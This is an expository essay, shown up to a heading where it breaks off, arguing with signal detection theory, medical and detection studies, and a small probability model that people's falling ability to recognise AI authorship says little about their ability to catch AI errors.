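# Why declining detection of AI authorship does not imply declining detection of AI errors

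## Judging who made a text and judging whether it is right

Authorship detection means judging whether a person or a machine made a text, an image or an answer. Error detection means judging whether content is wrong, flawed or unsafe, whoever made it. People have become poor at authorship detection. In many experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and later language models, readers have done little better than chance. Some take this as a sign that people are also losing the ability to notice when AI is wrong. This would be serious, because hospitals, companies and regulators rely on people to check what AI systems produce.

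Judging who made a text can be very different from judging whether it is right, as two drug doses from the same chatbot show. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2024 test in which three chatbots had to give the largest safe dose of a local anaesthetic for each of ten imaginary patients. For the first patient, ChatGPT gave 165 mg of ropivacaine, exactly the reference value. For the third, whose lidocaine was part of a mixture with another anaesthetic, it gave 270 mg, although the safe maximum was 40 mg.

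A chatbot wrote both answers, and a reader might guess that from the phrasing or the length. To check whether the answers are right, the reader needs the patient's height and weight, has to know that the limit drops by 20% for one risk factor, such as failing kidneys, and by 30% for two or more, and must allow for the other drug in the mixture. The prose doesn't help with any of this, and the figure 270 looks no more machine-made than the figure 165.

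A cue is a feature that a judge uses to decide. An odd turn of phrase can be a cue to authorship, and a false fact can be a cue to error. Sometimes the only cue to an error is one word. Patients with autoimmune conditions take the drug methotrexate once a week, and the British government notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* warns that taking it daily by mistake can lead to a fatal overdose. Changing "weekly" to "daily" in a well-written leaflet would make it dangerous without changing any cue to who wrote it.

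People make mistakes too, so there are four kinds of text: correct and incorrect text by people, and correct and incorrect text by AI. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, on 70 real questions about medicines that clinicians had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School. A clinical pharmacologist with 23 years of experience read all 140 answers without labels and marked those that contained factual errors.

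| | No wrong information found | Wrong information found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 58 | 12 |
| Written by ChatGPT 3.5 | 31 | 39 |

Detecting authorship means sorting these answers by who wrote them, while detecting errors means sorting them by whether they are right. A reader who could always tell the physicians' answers from ChatGPT's would still need to check both sets for errors, and one who found all 51 flawed answers might still not know who wrote each of them.

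The counts are one expert's judgments. The evaluators sometimes treated an omission as an error, which probably inflates the physicians' count of 12. The pharmacologist also correctly guessed the origin of every ChatGPT answer, and may have judged those answers more strictly as a result.

In this set, authorship was a useful hint because ChatGPT's answers were wrong about three times as often as the physicians'. How useful it is depends on the model and the question. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a quality score for chatbots' advice on kidney patients ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot, so a reader who knew only that an AI wrote the advice could not tell how good it was.

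### The inference in steps

A model generation is a set of AI models released at about the same time or of about the same capability. With that term in hand, the inference from authorship to error runs as follows:

1. Authorship detection falls from one model generation to the next.
2. The faculty that people use to recognise AI authorship is the same faculty that they use to find errors.
3. Therefore error detection also falls from one model generation to the next.

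Step 2 is the doubtful one. People who make the inference seldom state this step, and "faculty" is too vague to test. A testable version is that people find errors using the same features that reveal AI authorship.

Some features of a text help a reader judge both who wrote it and whether it is right. In the Hannover set, ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. A pharmacologist would know that this is wrong and may well suspect that a machine wrote it. The physicians' worst slips were omissions, such as failing to name the blood-pressure drug moxonidine as a possible cause of a patient's depression. A reader who knows the drug can catch that omission without learning anything about who wrote the answer. The cues overlap only in part, and the smaller the overlap, the weaker the inference from worse detection of authorship to worse detection of errors.

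### Catch rates, false alarms and d′

The conclusion in step 3 is also ambiguous. Reviewers might be getting worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones, or they might be as able as before but more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how observers detect faint signals in noise, distinguishes these possibilities.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones. The experimenters know which are flawed because they inserted the errors, which are called planted flaws. If the reviewer flags 80 of the flawed answers and 30 of the sound ones, the catch rate (called the hit rate in many papers) is 80% and the false alarm rate is 30%.

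Now imagine that every answer leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression that something is off. Flawed answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the two rates are enough to work it out:

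d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For this reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.4. A d′ of 0 would mean the reviewer flags sound answers as often as flawed ones.

Where the reviewer sets the threshold is a separate matter. Response bias is a judge's general readiness to give one answer, such as "correct" or "human", whatever the item. Its usual index is c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. Here a negative c marks someone who flags readily, and a positive c someone who wants a lot of evidence first. Compare the reviewer above, A, with two others:

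| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 50% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.8 |

A and C have the same catch rate, and B has the lowest. But C could have caught as many errors by flagging four in five answers at random. B distinguishes flawed answers from sound ones as well as A does but objects less readily. If a reviewer moved from A's threshold for objecting to B's over several model generations, the catch rate would fall by 30 percentage points with no loss in the ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones.

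Raw accuracy is also misleading because flaws are usually rare. If 50 answers in 1,000 are flawed, and Reviewer A catches 40 of them but wrongly flags 285 of the 950 sound ones, Reviewer A is right 70.5% of the time. Someone who approves all 1,000 without reading them catches no flaws but is right 95% of the time.

Bias can be useful. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that in pill dispensing, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss can lead to a dispensing error, so it makes sense to flag readily. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt them when the person is more accurate. Bias becomes a problem when it changes and nobody measures it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how an AI's recommendation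 can change how much evidence an analyst requires, and with it the kind of mistake the analyst makes, while the performance figures look the same.

Comparing studies requires care with signs. In *Beyond AI advice*, a negative c means readiness to accept what the AI says, nearly the reverse of its meaning in the table above. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* uses the same formula for d′ to assess people who judge AI debates, but counts a hit when the judge recognises a true claim.

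The same arithmetic works for authorship. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) treats AI teammates as the signal and human teammates as the noise, so the catch rate is the share of AI teammates that participants call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human teammates they call AI. (Perfect scores need a small correction because z(100%) is infinite. The common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 70 out of 70 becomes 70.5 out of 71.) Here too, bias can look like skill, because a reader who calls every text human is right about all the human ones.

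### When one measure can stand in for another

Authorship detection and error detection can be scored on the same scale without being the same ability. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits do. Anyone who uses a measure of one thing as a substitute for a measure of another first has to show that the two move together.

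For step 2, that means asking the same people both questions about the same material, as a few experiments have done. The inference is about a trend, so it also needs evidence across model generations. Even if careful readers beat careless ones at both tasks in any one year, that would not show that the two abilities decline together as models improve.

In the Hannover study, readers' almost perfect scores at recognising AI authorship were of little use for predicting which errors they would report. The pharmacologist and two less experienced physicians recognised 70, 70 and 69 of the 70 ChatGPT answers as AI-made, but reported wrong information in 39, 23 and 32 of them. Krichevsky and colleagues rated the agreement on errors as insufficient, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.486. Three people are too few to establish a correlation, and without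 an independent answer key nobody can say how many of the reported errors were real.

### Error detection in human oversight

The people for whom error detection matters most usually already know that an AI produced the output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that such oversight depends on overseers who reliably detect errors. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors and propose using signal detection theory to study how people detect them. In this framework, sensitivity is how well overseers can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

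The scheme is straightforward for inaccuracy, since a classification is either right or wrong. For unfairness, somebody must first choose a standard, because without one nobody can tell a correct detection from a false alarm. Langer and colleagues also give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity or bias. They offer a framework rather than measurements, but the distinction between sensitivity and bias matters in practice. A manager can quickly change staff's bias by telling them to keep the queue moving, but raising their sensitivity takes knowledge, time or better information.

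Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop this idea further in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They argue that overseers must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. The cues they list include outputs that break the rules of the field, mismatches with valid external benchmarks and trustworthy confidence estimates. These cues are meant to help overseers judge whether the system is working properly, not whether a machine produced the output.

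The same holds for an AI planner, a system that proposes a course of action for people or other systems to assess before anyone carries it out. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where a tool named DocBot drafts treatment plans and doctors review and possibly adapt them. The doctors know that DocBot wrote every plan, so all their cases sit in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, and their whole job is to judge whether each plan belongs in the left-hand or the right-hand cell.

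The Hannover counts show how useful authorship detection is to a judge without subject knowledge. Suppose a judge knows no pharmacology but always recognises ChatGPT's answers and flags every one. Measured against the pharmacologist's verdicts on all 140 answers, this judge would catch 39 of the 51 flawed answers (76%) and wrongly flag 31 of the 89 sound ones (35%), for a respectable d′ of about 1.1. Given only the 70 answers from ChatGPT, the same judge would flag them all and so fail to distinguish the flawed answers from the sound ones.

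Reviewers who know that an AI produced something can still miss serious problems with it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with the help of an AI system, and lowered the system's accuracy in stages from 90% to zero. The participants all knew that the recommendations came from an AI. Afterwards, before being asked directly about changes in the system, six of the 48 said they had noticed the decline.

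## How well people and software recognise AI authorship

The inference starts from the claim that detection of AI authorship declines from one model generation to the next. The best-known evidence for this claim dates from 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The company's researchers took 25 headlines and their subheadings from the news site newser.com and had models of eight sizes write matching articles of about 200 words. For each model, around 80 people in the United States took a quiz that mixed its articles with the real ones. They could rate each article as very likely human, more likely human, more likely machine or very likely machine, or answer "I don't know". The researchers excluded the "I don't know" answers and counted how many of the rest were correct. They also ran the quiz with a deliberately bad model to check that people were paying attention.

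| Model | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3 Small | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13B | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 175B (the full model) | 52% | 49–54% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a reader who favours neither answer, 76% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 and 52% to a d′ of about 0.1. With articles of around 500 words, readers again got 52% right for the full model, compared with 88% for the control.

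OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law to the data points, a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. The measured accuracy fell less smoothly. It dropped 24 percentage points between the smallest model and the largest, including 15 in the first step, from Small to Medium. It then rose by seven points for Large, but the confidence intervals for Medium and Large just overlap, so the rise may be chance.

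These models were all released together but differed in size, so the table compares levels of capability, not years. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared 13 models released between February 2019 and April 2024. They asked 2,340 people in the UK to sort human from AI writing in material for a fake political campaign, such as news articles, social media posts and replies. Each participant saw items by human writers and by one of the models. Items by newer models tended to pass as human more often (the correlation between model age and pass rate was −0.82). Those by GPT-2 and T5, both from 2019, passed least often, while those by Llama 3, the newest model, passed 62% of the time.

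The trend had exceptions. Llama 2, from 2023, sometimes refused to write the material, and a refusal obviously comes from a chatbot. Readers also mistook text by a late-2022 version of GPT-3.5 for human writing more often than text by GPT-4, which came out a few months later.

A change in bias can't explain the overall trend, because readers who had only become more willing to answer "human" would also have said it more often about the human writers' items. Instead, the more often readers took a model's text for human, the less often they recognised the human writers as human, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two rates. Participants probably expected about half the items to be AI-made, which would push the two rates in opposite directions, but a reader who makes more mistakes of both kinds is still worse at telling the two apart.

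### Readers in 2025 and 2026

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. The studies differed too much for a pooled average, so Ramos calculated an accuracy and a confidence interval for each of their 34 results. Eight were clearly above chance, one was clearly below, and 25 were compatible with guessing.

Voices were the easiest to recognise. All three results on voices were above chance, compared with three of the seven on images and two of the 24 on text. For documents that people use to judge a writer's competence, such as application statements, essays and manuscripts, average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%.

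The count of eight probably understates readers' ability to recognise AI writing, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many items each one judged. For example, two raters recognised AI-written statements in applications to a physical therapy programme with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with a sample size of two, their result counts as compatible with guessing. The larger studies are more informative, but their results conflict. Saucier and colleagues found that 565 people were essentially guessing when they judged whether social media accounts were bots, while Szabó and colleagues found that 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the authorship of 66% of stories.

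Ramos also searched a single database and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 hits. The studies cover only two years, so they show that most readers did poorly in 2025 and 2026 but not that detection declined. The evidence of a decline comes from comparisons like those of OpenAI and Williams and colleagues.

### Conditions that change the result

In some of the reviewed studies, accuracy varied widely between conditions. Högemann and colleagues found that 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Kober, Streit and Wood had 21 women converse with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% when the women knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI, and 52% when they didn't. The sample is tiny, but the 33-point gap is larger than the drop in detection accuracy from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest.

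Outside the laboratory, people usually get no such warning. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books three stars or fewer. Only 4.4% expressed suspicion that AI had written the book, but the share was 35.1% for books about generative AI. Some reviewers pointed to evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies or an author who doesn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which suggests that an accusation of AI authorship is sometimes a complaint about quality. Nobody knows which of the books were AI-written, so the figures can't show how often reviewers recognised AI authorship.

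The instructions a model receives also matter. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Because interrogators had to choose one of the two, a general readiness to answer "human" couldn't affect the score. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for paid studies.

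Each model played with two different prompts. The first was little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, with some background on the game and recent news. The second added a persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Model | Group | With persona | Without persona |
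|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific | 76% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Students | 45% | 26% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Prolific | 65% | 47% |

Across both groups combined, the persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. At 73%, interrogators did worse than chance. They evidently noticed some difference between the two partners but took it as a sign that the model was the human.

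Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which interrogators took for the human in 23% of games. The same model fooled people when given the persona, so a figure for how detectable GPT-4.5 is means little without the instructions it was given.

### When newer models are easier to recognise, and readers who are hard to fool

A newer model can be easier to recognise than its predecessor. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected short justifications for choices in 60 scenarios, many of them moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. People wrote some of the justifications, and two OpenAI models, davinci-002 and its successor davinci-003, wrote the rest. New participants then guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, with a small bonus for every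 correct answer. The group that judged davinci-002 was right 64% of the time, and the group that judged davinci-003 was right 71%.

Both models belong to the GPT-3.5 family and were years old when the study came out, so the result is weak evidence of how well people recognise text from current systems. But it does show that progress within one generation of models can make their text easier to recognise. The kind of text also matters. In the election experiments of Williams and colleagues, the GPT-3.5 model davinci-003 did better than GPT-4 at passing for human.

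A larger exception concerns the readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them by people and half by AI. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so the topic gave nothing away. The first 60 articles, with AI texts by GPT-4o, went to two kinds of reader:

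| Readers | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use chatbots for writing | 56.7% | about 52% | 4.03 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | about 4% | 4.39 |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and more than 3 for the second. The first group was nearly guessing but felt almost as confident as the second, which was nearly always right, so people can't judge their own accuracy from how confident they feel.

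The five experienced readers then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o articles put through an extra round of paraphrasing, and articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. The last batch was o1-pro articles written to evade detection. The readers' majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, an o1-pro article that was not written to evade detection.

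Five people are a small sample, and the vote hides differences between them. One caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% of those by a new model, o1-pro, and none of the disguised ones.

The way the researchers found the readers makes the result more convincing, though. One person in a pilot group, who edited AI text daily, scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did well without training or feedback. If the first score had been luck, the four recruits should have done no better than other readers.

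Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no consistent link between how often their participants used chatbots and how well they identified the machine. The results may differ because these participants judged from a median of eight chat messages, while the freelancers read whole articles. Asking a chatbot questions also gives less practice in noticing its style than editing its prose does.

### Software

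Software has become better at recognising AI authorship, while most readers have become worse. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI models one document at a time and asked who had written it, with no web access, tools or examples. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for this purpose. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly called one AI-written and Pangram none.

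The researchers also tested 72 models released since July 2024 on a smaller sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 from 2026. Among the 61 models with a score on a standard index of general capability, that score had a correlation of 0.94 with detection accuracy for prose and ideas combined.

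Mixed authorship is harder to recognise. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's part in 81% of cases where a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written, rewritten or polished the prose, compared with 96.5% for fully AI-written texts. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counts any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in one dataset the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words.

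The models that write and the models that detect change at the same time, and *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. Fifteen models from three generations each wrote 1,000 texts, and every model then judged all 15,000, along with 1,000 texts written by people. Average accuracy was 52.0% for the oldest detectors, 60.5% for the middle generation and 93.7% for those from 2026.

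The next table shows how each generation of detectors performed on texts by the 2026 models. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from the average rates. A positive c here means a bias against calling a text AI-written.

| Detectors | Catch rate on 2026 texts | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024–25 | 51.9% | 36.5% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
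| 2026 | 86.6% | 3.6% | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The oldest detectors labelled nearly every text as human. The middle generation caught far more AI texts, but mostly because it flagged all texts more readily, and its ability to tell AI text from human text hardly improved. Only the 2026 detectors could distinguish the two well.

Newer writing was still somewhat harder to recognise. The 2026 detectors missed 13.4% of texts by models of their own generation, compared with 7.2% and 6.1% of texts by the two earlier generations. Using a newer detector improved detection much more than using a newer writing model reduced it.

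The false alarm rates in the two studies differ widely. A rate of 3.6% means 360 false accusations for every 10,000 human authors, while one in 9,687 means about one. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap. Yuan and colleagues averaged over eight models, some much weaker than others, and most of their texts were 150 to 300 words long. Desai and colleagues used texts averaging 751 words and removed any they couldn't trust to be human-written. A teacher who checks a short essay with an arbitrary chatbot should expect a false alarm rate closer to 3.6%.

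Desai and colleagues suggest that the models recognise AI writing partly because they now train on web text, much of it machine-written. Similar exposure would also explain how the freelancers who worked with chatbot prose learned to recognise it.

Software can recognise AI text that most readers can't, so AI writing still differs from human writing. Unaided readers notice the difference less often than they used to, though this decline is best documented for written text and for readers without long practice in editing chatbot prose. Warning readers or changing the model's instructions can change how often readers notice as much as several model generations do.

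### Labels required by law

A label can tell readers who made something so that they don't have to work it out, and the European Union now requires labels or hidden marks in many cases. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form software can read. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that day, while older systems had until 2 December 2026. The law amending the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

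A machine-readable mark helps a reader only if some program checks for it and displays the result. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that, since 2 August 2026, companies that make or use AI have had to put visible labels on content that looks authentic but isn't. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

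Labels on AI content may influence how people judge the content itself, but the EU's duty to label has gaps. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways publishers can qualify for an exemption. The software company Usercentrics describes an exemption for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication. According to FEDIL, material already public when the duties began needs no label either. The absence of a label therefore proves little about authorship, because an unlabelled article in the EU may be by a person, or it may be AI-written and exempt, older than the rules or in breach of them.

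## Why a fall in authorship detection can leave error detection unchanged

When a text has no label, readers have to judge its authorship from cues. These include error cues (false facts, contradictions and non sequiturs) and style cues (such as a favourite phrase, a formal tone or frequent use of "I"). As a rough test, a cue is a style cue if an editor could remove it without changing what the text claims. By this test, repetition, long words and clumsy grammar are style cues, even though a teacher might mark some of them as mistakes.

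Detecting AI authorship depends on detecting errors only when readers treat errors as a sign of AI writing, because they must first notice that a claim is false.

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers described both kinds of cue that might help people recognise news articles written by GPT-3. They wrote that factual inaccuracies can indicate that the model wrote an article because, unlike a reporter, it has no access to the facts behind the headline. They also listed repetition, non sequiturs and unusual phrasing, but thought these were often too subtle for readers to notice.

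### What readers go by

When models were weaker, errors were the best cue that a text was machine-written. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues had university students play a game with ten-sentence passages. Each passage began with human writing, and most switched at some point to text by a language model, usually a version of GPT-2. Students read one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They earned five points for stopping at the right sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early. They could also pick a reason for their choice.

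The average score was 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 for random play. Students who cited a breach of common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction of an earlier sentence averaged more than 2.5 points. Those who cited generic text averaged 1.92, and those who cited grammar averaged 1.78. Students cited common sense especially often for recipes. A step that adds cream when the ingredients list has none probably comes from a machine, so a reader who notices this error also identifies the author. If all authorship detection worked this way, step 2 of the inference would be correct.

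*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb profiles. In the three main experiments, half the texts came from real online profiles and half from GPT-2 or GPT-3. Participants identified the source correctly 51.7% of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each judgment whether they were right helped much.

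The participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so they weren't answering at random. To find out what they based their answers on, the researchers measured features of each text's wording and had another 1,300 people mark texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted one regression to predict whether readers would call a text AI-written and another to predict whether it really was. The table shows some of the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the feature raises the odds of "AI" and a value below 1 means that it lowers them.

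| Feature | Kind of cue | Readers call it AI | It is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Error | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | Style | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammar mistakes | Style | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | Style | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | Style | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | Style | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | Style | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear effect) |
| Family words | Style | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |

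Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing. But they also suspected texts with grammar mistakes, rare word pairs or long words, which were all more common in the human profiles. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, although family came up about equally often in human and AI profiles. According to the researchers, readers who relied only on nonsense and repetition could have reached 58.8% accuracy.

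In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues trained software on the participants' judgments and used it to select AI profiles that readers would probably take for human. Readers judged these profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. Jakesch and colleagues point out that writing about family requires no advance in machine intelligence. Writing about family also doesn't make a false claim harder to spot.

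Readers who are good at authorship detection also rely largely on style. The experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. One of them noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. The readers mentioned quotations in 22.3% of explanations. An invented quotation is a factual error, but they mostly judged quotations by how they sounded, such as whether every expert spoke in the same formal way. The researchers didn't investigate factual accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important cue for these readers.

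Studies of conversation have found similar results. In the Turing tests of Jones and Bergen, the reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts concerned linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 participants worked in small online groups without knowing which teammates were AI. They were barely better than chance at recognising the AI teammates (d′ = 0.12), although software could tell the two apart with high accuracy from the chat logs. The participants relied on reply speed, fluency and whether a teammate seemed scripted, which had little to do with who was AI.

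### A model of the reader's verdict

A small model shows how the two kinds of cue combine. It uses five probabilities:

- e is the probability that an AI text contains an error, and e₀ is the same for a human text.
- s is the probability that the reader spots an error that is there. This is the catch rate for errors, and for now it is the same whoever wrote the text.
- t is the probability that the style of an AI text makes the reader suspect a machine, and t₀ is the same for a human text.

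The reader answers "AI" after spotting an error or finding the style suspicious, and otherwise answers "human". An AI text therefore passes as human only if neither happens. The probability that the reader spots no error is 1 − es, and the probability that the style raises no suspicion is 1 − t. If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the probability that the text passes, so:

P("AI" | AI text) = 1 − (1 − es)(1 − t)

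P("AI" | human text) = 1 − (1 − e₀s)(1 − t₀)

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: AI texts that the reader calls AI, and human texts that the reader calls human.

Suppose e = 0.6, e₀ = 0.1, s = 0.5, t = 0.3 and t₀ = 0.1. These values are invented, but the two error rates are not far from the 56% for ChatGPT and 17% for physicians in the Hannover study. An AI text then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the reader recognises 51% of AI texts. A human text passes with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Balanced accuracy is the average of 51% and 85.5%, or about 68%.

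Now suppose a newer model makes as few errors as people do and writes in a style no more suspicious than theirs, so that e and t both fall to 0.1. The two formulas become identical, so the reader calls AI texts and human texts "AI" equally often, and balanced accuracy is 50% for every value of s. In the table, e₀ and t₀ stay at 0.1 throughout.

| Situation | e | t | s | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Balanced accuracy |
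|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 51.0% | 14.5% | 68% |
| Newer AI, same error detection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 50% |
| Newer AI, better error detection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 50% |
| Newer AI, much worse error detection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 50% |
| Older AI, much worse error detection | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 34.2% | 10.9% | 62% |

Authorship detection falls from 68% to 50% whether readers still catch half of all errors, catch nine in ten, or catch only one in ten, so we can't tell from that fall alone which of these happened. In the last row, the AI texts stay the same and readers lose most of their ability to find errors, yet authorship detection falls by only about seven percentage points.

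Looking at the two rates separately doesn't solve the problem, because two readers can have the same rates but catch different shares of errors. A reader with s = 0.5 and t = t₀ = 0.1 catches half of all errors and calls 14.5% of each kind of text AI. A reader with s = 0 and t = t₀ = 0.145 catches no errors but also calls 14.5% of each kind AI, because they are slightly more suspicious of style.

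Rearranging the formulas shows why error detection has so little influence:

Balanced accuracy = ½ + ½(t − t₀) + ½s[e(1 − t) − e₀(1 − t₀)]

The second term is the contribution of style. Error detection appears only in the third term, where s multiplies the expression in square brackets, which compares how often AI texts and human texts contain an error without also having a suspicious style. With the values for older AI, balanced accuracy is 0.6 + 0.165s, or 60% for a reader who misses every error and 76.5% for one who catches them all. As AI's error rate approaches the human one and its style stops standing out, the bracketed expression shrinks to zero, and authorship scores then provide no information about s.

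In the experiments of Jakesch and colleagues, people who marked the self-descriptions judged 13.6% of the AI texts and 9.6% of the human texts nonsensical. If these figures are accurate, a reader who spotted every piece of nonsense but ignored style would identify authorship with a balanced accuracy of only 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Dating profiles also contain few claims that a stranger could check, so a low authorship score on them is hardly evidence about error detection.

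If people make more errors than the AI, the expression in brackets can become negative. With e = 0.1, e₀ = 0.3 and t = t₀ = 0.1, a reader who catches half of all errors has a balanced accuracy of 45.5%, and one who catches nine in ten has about 42%. The second reader is worse at identifying authorship because they notice more of the errors in human writing and wrongly attribute those texts to the AI.

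Authorship scores also don't measure how many errors get past readers. With older AI, in the table's first row, 30 of every 100 AI texts contain an error that the reader misses. With newer AI and much worse error detection, the figure is nine, because the texts contain far fewer errors.

### When AI errors are harder to spot

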